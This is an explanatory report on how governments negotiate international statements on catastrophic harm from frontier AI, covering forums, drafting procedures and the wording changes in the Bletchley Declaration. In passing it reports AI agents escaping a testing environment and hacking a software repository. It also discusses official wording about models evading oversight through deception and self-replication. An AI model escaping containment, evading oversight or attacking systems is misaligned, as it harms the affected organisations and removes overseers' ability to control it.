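# How governments negotiate international statements on catastrophic harm from frontier AI

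## What these statements are and how a draft becomes an agreed text

International statements on frontier AI are short documents in which governments jointly describe the harm that the most capable AI systems could do and what they intend to do about it. The best known, the Bletchley Declaration, began as a draft dated 16 October 2023, which the UK government sent to the people it had invited to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted the draft's central warning of "significant, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and reported that officials wanted final wording by 25 October. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a revised version (UK government, 2023).

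### Four terms

The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives a working definition of frontier AI: general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm at that level. Examples include the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Because the definition depends on the best models available today, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer qualifies.

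Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. For example, an attacker might have a model find a weak point in a hospital's network and then write the code to exploit it.

Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily correct. A small-scale warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, according to *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* in The Straits Times. Governments worry about a larger incident of this kind that nobody manages to stop.

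Catastrophic harm is the gravest harm that these statements name, and the governments at Bletchley did not define it. *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence* (Chan and Lawless, 2023) reports that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave massive cyberattacks and bioweapons formulated with AI as examples in a London speech on the day of the declaration. The term describes the size of a harm, not its cause. Either misuse or loss of control could lead to a catastrophe, though most cases of either would be far less severe.

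### The kinds of text, and what each binds a government to do

Governments that want legal duties write a treaty. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it, and in many countries ratification needs a vote in parliament. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to carry out the treaty in good faith. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, although its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024.

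The rules for passing a United Nations resolution depend on the body. In the General Assembly, each member state has one vote and a majority is enough (two thirds on important questions), though sponsors usually try for consensus. The Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024. Assembly resolutions are recommendations, but the Security Council can oblige all UN members to act. A Council decision needs the support of nine of its fifteen members and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom or France.

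Most international texts on frontier AI are joint communiqués, though they are often titled "declaration" or "statement". Every government that issues a joint communiqué has to accept all of it. The text creates no legal duty, but it does create a political obligation, because other governments, journalists and members of parliament can later quote it to a minister and ask what came of it.

One objector's power depends on the forum. In a closed group such as the G20, a single refusal can block the communiqué. The host of an AI summit can avoid this by publishing the text with the names of those who agree. In Paris in February 2025, 61 countries signed without the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, a report by the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz.

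Ministers can also issue this sort of text. A ministerial statement needs the agreement of the ministers taking part and commits their governments politically, in practice mostly within the ministers' own portfolios. Formal approval may come after the meeting. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, held its summit in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December 2024, but EU member states finished approving the ministerial declaration on 19 December, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024).

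A chair's statement needs only the host's agreement and commits no other government. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, issued one in the autumn of 2026 after G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta. Diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* said this had long been the plan because of the rifts over Ukraine, Iran, tariffs and the South China Sea. A host can also issue one to record more than an agreed text contains, as the UK government did with its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

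On the second day at Bletchley, the UK government published *Safety Testing* (2023), a hybrid in which a chair's statement set out what ten countries, the EU and ten AI developers had recognised about testing models. China, which had agreed to the main declaration the day before, was not in this smaller group.

In an open call, a few governments that already agree settle the wording, publish it with the first signatories' names and invite others to sign the text as it stands. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched one such call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. It is not binding. It creates no UN agency and specifies no technical threshold at which anyone would have to intervene (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier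 AI models*, 2026).

Companies can sign open calls too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Its signatories "commit" to, among other things, strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The word "commit" does not imply a legal obligation here. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French presidency's announcement contained neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions.

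### Why governments fight over words that bind nobody

Officials take care over a text that no court can enforce, partly because a non-binding text can still lead to new work. At Bletchley the participants agreed to meet again in 2024 and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. A ministry that wants staff or money for such work can cite that agreement. Governments that oppose the work therefore try to keep such commitments out of the text. Before the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026, for example, a White House official said that Washington would press the other members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*).

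Domestic law is another reason. Milligan and Deutsch reported that in October 2023 the European Commission wanted any agreed approach to match the EU's AI legislation. If the Commission had accepted a text that took a different approach, opponents of the legislation could have cited that text against the EU.

When an agreement is left unwritten, outsiders may be unable to tell exactly what was agreed. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. Outsiders have only one side's paraphrase, which doesn't specify whether "involved" means that an officer approves each strike or that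 an officer is somewhere in the chain of command, and neither government has formally confirmed either meaning.

Negotiators can spend time even on a change of label. The Trump administration calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and the White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When Rubio met his Australian, Indian and Japanese counterparts in Atlanta, their joint statement used the American term six times, each time with an asterisk. The footnote explained that in the other three countries the term refers to artificial intelligence. No one has shown that any duty depended on the term, but a government that accepts a word in one statement will find it harder to refuse in the next.

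### From the first draft to the agreed text

The host government writes the first draft, which gives it an advantage because everyone else must argue for changes to existing text. A host may send other papers with the draft, as Britain did when it attached a proposal for an expert panel that would compile an annual report on the science of AI safety. Early drafts also contain placeholders. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of the declaration for the New Delhi summit that officials circulated in Brussels, has "(number)" in place of the count of countries and lists the endorsing countries as A, B and C.

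Each foreign ministry then passes the draft to the other ministries with a stake in it (technology, trade, defence, the interior), collects their objections and sends amendments back to the host. Outsiders usually can't see this stage. The EU is an exception because the European Commission negotiates these texts for 27 member states and needs their authority even for what Brussels calls a "non-binding instrument", which leaves a paper trail.

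The statement for the AI Action Summit in Paris, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, shows how quickly these texts can be negotiated. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2025), the member states authorised the Commission on 2 December 2024 to negotiate, and the Commission brought drafts to their working party on telecommunications on 14, 21 and 31 January. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a version dated 30 January, in which the number of countries taking part was still "XX". Officials in Vienna logged the 31 January version, the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 3 February. The Commission submitted the final text on 4 February. National officials thus had about three weeks to discuss drafts and then a few days to accept or reject the final text.

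While officials in each capital comment on the draft, the sherpas, who negotiate the summit text on their leaders' behalf, go through it together paragraph by paragraph, in person or by video. After each round, the host sends out a new version.

Square brackets mark text the sherpas have not settled. If a delegation had objected to "catastrophic" in the British draft, the next version would have read "significant[, even catastrophic,] harm", and the brackets would have stayed until the delegation gave way, the others dropped the phrase or somebody found a third wording. Brackets can also hold two competing verbs. Sherpas settle the easy brackets early and often trade concessions on the hard ones. For example, one government might accept an adjective in the fourth paragraph in return for a deletion in the ninth. Negotiators therefore like to insist that nothing is agreed until everything is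 agreed, meaning that a concession on one bracket lapses if the bargain it belongs to fails.

The most common way to remove a bracket is to use agreed language, meaning words from an earlier text that the same governments have already accepted. A delegation that objects to its own past words has to explain what has changed. The Bletchley Declaration contains the phrase "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and the New Delhi draft, more than two years later, has "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects". The overlap may be chance, but it fits the typical pattern of reuse, in which negotiators keep the structure of a sentence but can change the politically contested noun.

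Once few or no brackets remain, the chair may put the text under a silence procedure, sending governments what it regards as the final version with a deadline, perhaps a day or two away. A government that objects "breaks silence" in writing, which reopens the text. If no government objects by the deadline, the text is agreed. This method favours agreement because lukewarm governments can let the text pass without endorsing it explicitly, while any opponent has to come forward and take responsibility for the delay.

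The EU approved the Paris statement through a stricter version of this procedure, in which silence did not count as approval. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked each delegation on 5 February to state whether it authorised the Commission to endorse the text. The Council extended the procedure twice, and it closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour, as the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records. On 7 February delegations received the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with a small correction to the title.

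The last step is adoption or signature, which is less formal than those words suggest. The Bletchley Declaration has no signature block and ends with a list of "the countries represented", to which the British government added a note when New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. For New Delhi, EU delegations received the text for approval on 13 February 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). Observers expected publication on Friday 20 February, but the declaration emerged late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Nobody filled the blank left for the number of countries. In the version on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the participants are simply "from countries and international organizations",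 so the host does not have to amend the text when another government joins.

### The main texts since November 2023

The table gives the position at publication unless it notes a later change. "Yes" means that a government signed, endorsed or joined a consensus.

| Date | Text | Forum | Who agreed | US | China | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
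| 2 Nov 2023 | Chair's statement on safety testing | Same summit, smaller session | 10 countries, the EU and 10 developers, as named by the chair | Named | No | Named | Named |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | AI Seoul Summit, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | AI Seoul Summit, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
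| 11 Feb 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | AI Action Summit, Paris | 61 countries | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 21 Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | AI Impact Summit, India | 88 countries and international organisations; later 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early Sept 2026 | Principles on emerging technologies | G20 meeting, North Carolina | Consensus of the group, no signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
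| 21 Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Open call, alongside the UN General Assembly | Leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission | No | No | No | Yes |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris call for AI safety and security | Open call, after a remote meeting led by France | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society organisations | No | No | No | No |
| 15 Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative | 10 countries | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |

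Signatory totals vary with the source and with what is counted. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) included international organisations among the 88 endorsers, but the headline of Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) called them 88 countries. Bhavsar's article also confirms that the US, China, the EU and the UK all endorsed the text. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The Call for Control was issued with 22 names, two of them Finnish, and a day later Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21. Attendance is not a reliable guide to who signed, since the British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the Paris meeting of November 2026 but neither is on the list of those who signed that day.

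Two rows concern AI but not catastrophic harm. The G20 members agreed on principles for speeding up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The San Francisco Declaration is about protecting supply chains from theft, disruption and economic coercion, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the European Commission was due to sign it a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Both are in the table because they are the multilateral texts on AI that the United States joined in the autumn of 2026, in the same weeks that its name was missing from both open calls on safety.

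## Choosing the forum and who has to agree

Before a government drafts a statement on catastrophic harm, it has to decide which other governments will be able to reject the text. That decision largely determines how specific the wording can be, how many countries will support it and how long the work will take. In practice, drafters choose among five kinds of forum.

| Forum | Who has to accept the text | What speaks for it | What it costs |
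|---|---|---|---|
| Small group of similar governments, such as the G7 | Every member | Members trust each other enough to name specific threats, and their ministers meet often | China is absent, and outsiders can dismiss the result as the view of a club |
| Summit by invitation | Each government that wants its name on the text | The host picks the guests and can finish in weeks | Each new host can change the subject, and refusals are public |
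| G20 | Every member taking part | The United States, China, India, Russia and the EU all belong | Quarrels over trade or war can sink a paragraph on AI |
| UN General Assembly | Usually everyone, but a majority is enough if it comes to a vote | Almost every state takes part | Negotiations take months or years, and the wording is general |
| Open call | Only those who choose to sign | The wording can be as strong as the first signatories like | The governments with the most influence over frontier AI may stay away |

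### Small groups: the G7 in 2026

The Group of Seven (G7) is made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. The members are allies, so they can describe a hostile use of AI without a suspected state taking part in the negotiations. They are blunt on other subjects too. Their foreign ministers' declaration of November 2026 condemned China for providing weapons and military training to Russia (G7, 2026), which they could not have done in a group that needed China's consent.

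The G7 digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, under France's presidency. According to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026), they recognised that AI models can present risks and that malicious actors can misuse them, and they promised to deal with those risks in a way that favours innovation. Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026) reports that the misuses they named were cyberattacks and help with designing chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Even these seven allies had to do some bargaining. Boursorama reported that the main dispute with the United States concerned AI's energy impact rather than safety, and the final declaration treats that impact only as a matter of electricity consumption.

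The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and adopted nine statements unanimously, as French president Emmanuel Macron told reporters in remarks published by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Their paragraph on frontier AI is in an economic text, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it they ask finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the "emerging opportunities and potential risks" of AI, including for finance, and ask the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate". The paragraph does not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, which are not G7 members, also supported the statement.

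The discussion at Evian went further than that paragraph. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that, days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company had shut them down worldwide. The leaders therefore spent some of their time on a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* in The Straits Times. Even a small group of similar governments can be unequal. The other six wanted access that the United States controlled, which probably made them less willing to press it on wording.

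The foreign ministers' declaration of November was more specific. According to the Turkish news report *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi*, it has a separate heading for advanced AI models. There, the ministers warned that hostile states or non-state actors could use such models for cyber operations and crime, or to acquire and develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. All the dangers in this account are forms of misuse. The ministers also called for stronger security and resilience in AI governance.

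The United States accepted this text on 10 November, a day after the publication of the Paris open call, which it did not sign. It was evidently willing that autumn to endorse a warning about AI and weapons of mass destruction, at least among allies and in a document that created nothing new.

Ministers in a small group can also return to a subject quickly. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers met online, discussed how to report and respond to cyberattacks involving advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risk, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. The same month, G7 finance chiefs approved exercises to rehearse officials' response to a simulated AI-driven attack on the financial system, according to The News' *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. G7 leaders had asked their finance ministers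 and central bank governors to discuss the risks of AI only four months earlier, although warnings from the International Monetary Fund and central banks may have done as much to prompt the exercises.

Bitter regards the G7 as the main forum in which advanced economies deal with the leading AI companies, but he notes that it excludes China and leaves open whether it can claim universal legitimacy. If governments want to restrain every developer of frontier models, a G7 statement negotiated without China will not achieve that.

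### Summits by invitation and open calls

A host that wants both the United States and China at a summit can invite them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, defended his invitation to China in 2023 by arguing that a serious strategy on AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Both countries joined the agreement at Bletchley, only 16 days after the date on the British draft. Sunak had no standing rules to follow about whom to include, and no existing agenda to fit the discussion into.

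Each new host can also change the subject. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France held an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit, and the subject changed with the name. Drafters who want the word "catastrophic" to stay in successive summit statements have to persuade each new host. Refusals to sign also attract attention at a summit, because journalists compare the guest list with the list of signatories. When the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement in 2025, their refusal soon became the main news about it.

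Governments launching an open call don't need to persuade reluctant ones, which can decline to sign but cannot weaken the text. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the two calls launched in the autumn of 2026. Some governments will attend a meeting about a call without endorsing its text. After the remote meeting behind the Paris call of 9 November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. Japan can still sign the call.

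### The United Nations

Almost every state belongs to the UN, including many that have no frontier AI company and are not invited to smaller meetings. The priorities of these states shape what the General Assembly will adopt.

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, which was adopted on 21 March 2024. American diplomats negotiated it for more than three months, and more than 120 countries, including China, sponsored it. The preamble says that improper or malicious design and use of AI could slow sustainable development, widen inequality, lead to discrimination, and damage human rights and the integrity of information. It mentions severe harm only at the end of this list, where it says such use could "increase the potential risk for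 accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". The resolution's firmest instruction is that governments should refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.

China led *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. The resolution addresses the gap between rich and poor countries, and encourages governments to help developing countries with training, infrastructure and access to the technology. The main danger it describes is that those countries will fall further behind. Both resolutions leave out military uses of AI, and neither contains the word "catastrophic". China and the United States could sponsor each other's texts within four months partly because they did not have to agree on the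 worst that AI might do.

That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. At the G20, Russia's objection alone could have blocked the text. The Compact discusses AI risks in general terms, and it matters in practice because it promised an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

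Governments did not agree until 26 August 2025 on how the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance would work. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and each year summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Governments required the summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may report that a danger is growing but may not tell governments what to do about it. They scheduled the Dialogue, a meeting of governments and other interested parties, for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

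By February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the American position had changed. The Trump administration rejected any role for the UN in governing AI, and the appointments went to a vote. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly can therefore act on AI over American opposition, which the G7 and, normally, the G20 cannot. But most frontier AI companies are American, and the panel cannot compel them or their government to hand over information. The appointments also came seventeen months after the Compact, while a model can lose its place at the frontier within a few months.

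The Security Council can take up a subject quickly. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed it on the dangers of AI, as the Associated Press reported that month. A briefing requires no agreed text. If the Council voted on a binding decision, the United States and China would each be voting on limits to their own companies, and either could veto it. The Council is more useful to drafters for drawing attention to a danger than for negotiating how to describe it.

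### The G20 in 2026

The G20 brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It looks ideal on paper because it includes all the governments that matter most to frontier AI and is small enough for sherpas to negotiate a text line by line. But much depends on who holds the chair, as the G20's record in 2026, with the United States as host, shows.

The United States began by narrowing the G20 agenda, reducing 16 working groups to four tracks and making AI and other new technologies one of three main themes, alongside deregulation and energy (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). When the sherpas met in Washington at the end of June to work on the leaders' declaration, two delegation members complained that the Americans wanted to remove language on poverty, energy transition and gender (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

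The United States asked members not to create new oversight bodies for AI. Stan pointed out that this was an argument about procedure, because Washington was trying to block institutions that could write rules rather than proposing rules of its own. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system, had warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate danger to financial stability.

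G20 technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September and approved two texts by consensus. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* called the result a win for the Trump administration and reported that the principles call on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reported the same in Greek.

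The official wording of the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is milder and contains no sentence against new bodies. Ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to confine new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They also call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" when they govern new technologies, while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". Governments that oppose a global AI regulator and governments that want to keep discussing one can both quote that sentence in support. It is unclear whether Washington dropped its request during the talks or officials later overstated what the text says. Drafters should read the document itself, not the coverage, before treating anything in it as agreed language.

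The longer consensus statement, the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement, covers public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. Phrases such as "risk-based", "human-centric" and "protecting our peoples from risks" seem to have been added to win European and Canadian consent, though this is a guess from the wording. Neither text mentions frontier AI or names a large-scale harm that AI could cause. The ministers affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition.

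Participants did raise severe risks in Chapel Hill. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke of a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and insisted on close international coordination, InfoCom reported. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for international standards and oversight. The ministers adopted something closer to the view of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who, according to Business Standard, told governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and not hypothetical harm.

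The consensus also depended partly on who was invited. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles. But the local news report *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) includes an attendance list that omits South Africa, a member, and includes Poland, which is not a member. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Trump administration had decided not to invite South Africa to G20 meetings, over the objections of other members. A host that can exclude a likely objector has much more influence over a consensus than the rules suggest.

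Under a consensus rule, a government can block a statement only while it takes part in the negotiations. In November 2025 the Trump administration boycotted the G20 leaders' summit in Johannesburg, and the remaining members adopted a declaration with language on climate change that Washington had long opposed. The White House called the process "shameful", and a South African spokesperson replied that the text could not be renegotiated, according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*.

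In the autumn, the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta produced no joint text, for reasons unrelated to AI. European diplomats objected so strongly to the presence of Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, that Rubio cancelled the group photograph. The statement Rubio issued as chair lists priorities such as energy, food security and freedom of navigation, but no agreements. Even if a drafter had spent months getting a sentence on frontier AI into an Atlanta communiqué, it would have been lost with the rest of the text.

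When governments cannot agree on a whole statement, a partial consensus can save some of it. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* noted that China did not join the consensus on several paragraphs of a G20 statement that also dealt with the use of AI in fraud. This preserved the other paragraphs, but it would work poorly for a warning about catastrophic harm if the government that stood aside was one of the two leaders in AI.

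G20 members were still negotiating the leaders' declaration at the beginning of December, ahead of the summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The sherpas had discussed a draft at their third meeting in Washington, according to an early October report in Kommersant, *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (Коммерсантъ, 2026). In November Alexander Pankin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the text was built around economic problems and that parts of it needed considerable work (KP.RU, *МИД РФ сообщил о начале работы над декларацией саммита G20 в Майами*). The dispute that has since become public is about trade. *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (Осколкова, 2026) reports that the United States wants to revise world trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs, and that other members are resisting. The final consultations are due on 11 and 12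 December.

The leaders are due to receive the Carolina Principles on AI for formal adoption. Any government that wanted the Miami text to warn of severe harm would have to add the warning to principles that its own technology minister had already accepted without one. It may do better to wait until 2027, when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, intends to put AI at the forefront of the discussions, according to Libnanews.

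### Does a wider circle mean weaker words?

Diplomats often assume that each additional government dilutes a text, and comparing the G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 with the Chapel Hill texts of September supports this. The comparison is a reasonable test because the texts are about three months apart, ministers responsible for technology negotiated both, and every G7 government accepted both. The G7 ministers named cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons in May, but the larger group in September, which added China, Russia, India and ten others, named no such harm.

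The comparison has a weakness, however, because the chair changed along with the membership. France wanted AI safety on the G7's agenda, while the United States had called the Chapel Hill meeting to promote innovation and brought its own framework. The Chapel Hill text might have been much the same if only the G7 countries had attended. The G7's own record supports this suspicion. Less than three weeks after the May declaration, the leaders of the same seven countries issued their paragraph from Evian, which leaves out the weapons and treats frontier AI as a matter for finance officials.

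Bletchley fits the assumption even less well. There, 28 countries, including China, and the EU accepted the word "catastrophic". China also accepted the Carolina Principles, so its presence alone can't explain the difference between the two texts. The American government had changed in between, and so had the purpose of the meeting.

The number of governments therefore seems to matter less than how far the least willing one will go and who writes the first draft. A wider circle is more likely to contain a government that refuses, which is probably why the rule of thumb so often appears to work. But a drafter who keeps the group small may lose China's signature and gain nothing if the reluctant government is in the G7. It is better to find out early which government objects and to what. If it objects to a practical commitment but not to the description of the danger, the host can offer the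 description to everyone on the first day and the commitment to a smaller group on the second, as Britain did in 2023.

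## Naming the harm: from the British draft of 2023 to definitions with numbers

After governments settle who must accept a text, they still have to agree on how bad the danger is. The negotiators at Bletchley had about two weeks to do this. Bloomberg obtained the British draft of 16 October 2023, so outsiders can follow part of their work. Most of the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted from the draft appear in similar form in the final text, which the UK government published on 1 November.

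| Subject | Draft | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI systems | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Rank of misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
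| Loss of control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| What gives developers a special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" capabilities | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems |
| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
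| How people should build AI | "must be designed" | "should be designed" |

Bloomberg published only excerpts of the draft, and The National repeated the same quotations. A phrase known only from the declaration may also have been in the draft.

"Dangerous" occurs four times in the quoted passages and nowhere in the declaration, though "catastrophic" remained. Two of these uses come from a list that Milligan and Deutsch compiled from "the draft and other documents", so they could belong to an accompanying paper. But the sentences containing them reappear almost word for word in the declaration, so the draft is the more likely source.

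### What the changes did to the meaning

Researchers who test AI models use "dangerous capabilities" almost as a technical term for skills such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a network. The term leads readers to expect a list of such skills and a test for each, whereas "most significant capabilities" does not, because a capability can be significant by being useful. For example, nobody would object if a minister said that a model that designs proteins for new medicines has a significant capability.

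The declaration's new phrase also covers catastrophes caused by abilities that nobody had thought to list as dangerous. The other three replacements changed less, since "potentially harmful" means nearly the same as "potentially dangerous". All four let governments avoid calling a company's product dangerous.

"Serious" is, if anything, stronger than "significant", because a significant harm may only be large enough to notice. The negotiators may have made this change just to avoid repetition, since replacing "dangerous" with "significant" at the end of the sentence would have left the same adjective in it twice.

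The removal of the ranking matters more. The draft stated as fact that misuse and loss of control were the sources of the most significant frontier risks. In the declaration, they "may" give rise to "substantial" risks. A government that worried more about discrimination or disinformation could sign the later wording without conceding that its own concerns came second. An earlier paragraph of the declaration makes signing easier still for such a government, because it lists fairness, privacy, deceptive content and other issues and calls all of them "critically important".

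The largest change concerns loss of control. A system that "may seek to increase its own influence" has something like an aim, and experts disagreed in 2023 about whether AI systems could have such aims. "Alignment with human intent" means that a system does what people meant it to do. Governments did not have to take a side in the dispute to accept that systems sometimes fail at this. The wording covers both a system that pursues power and one that misreads a badly written instruction.

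The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 easily fit the declaration's wording. They fit the draft's wording only if one thinks they were seeking influence. But the draft made the danger easier to see, because it described people gradually losing control to a machine, while readers of the declaration have to know what "alignment" means to see any danger.

Not every edit softened the text. The draft said the risks arise partly because people do not fully understand the models' capabilities, and the declaration adds that those capabilities are "therefore hard to predict".

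### Who might have asked for them

Milligan and Deutsch's article, published on 19 October before the negotiators had finished, doesn't name any government that objected to "dangerous" or to the sentence about influence. The declaration doesn't record individual positions either. The European Commission is unlikely to have proposed cutting the language on control, because it had asked for attention to systems that escape control.

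In May 2024 ministers from 27 countries and the EU accepted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and gave deception and unauthorised self-replication as examples. This wording is at least as vivid as the sentence dropped from the British draft. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Brazil, China and Ireland also accepted the Seoul text, and Ireland belongs to the EU, which did accept it. According to MLex (2024), China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements.

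The evidence is too weak to conclude that China had the sentence removed in 2023. Governments' views may have changed in the six months between the two summits, Brazil is missing as well, and the British may have toned down their own draft after advice from scientists or companies.

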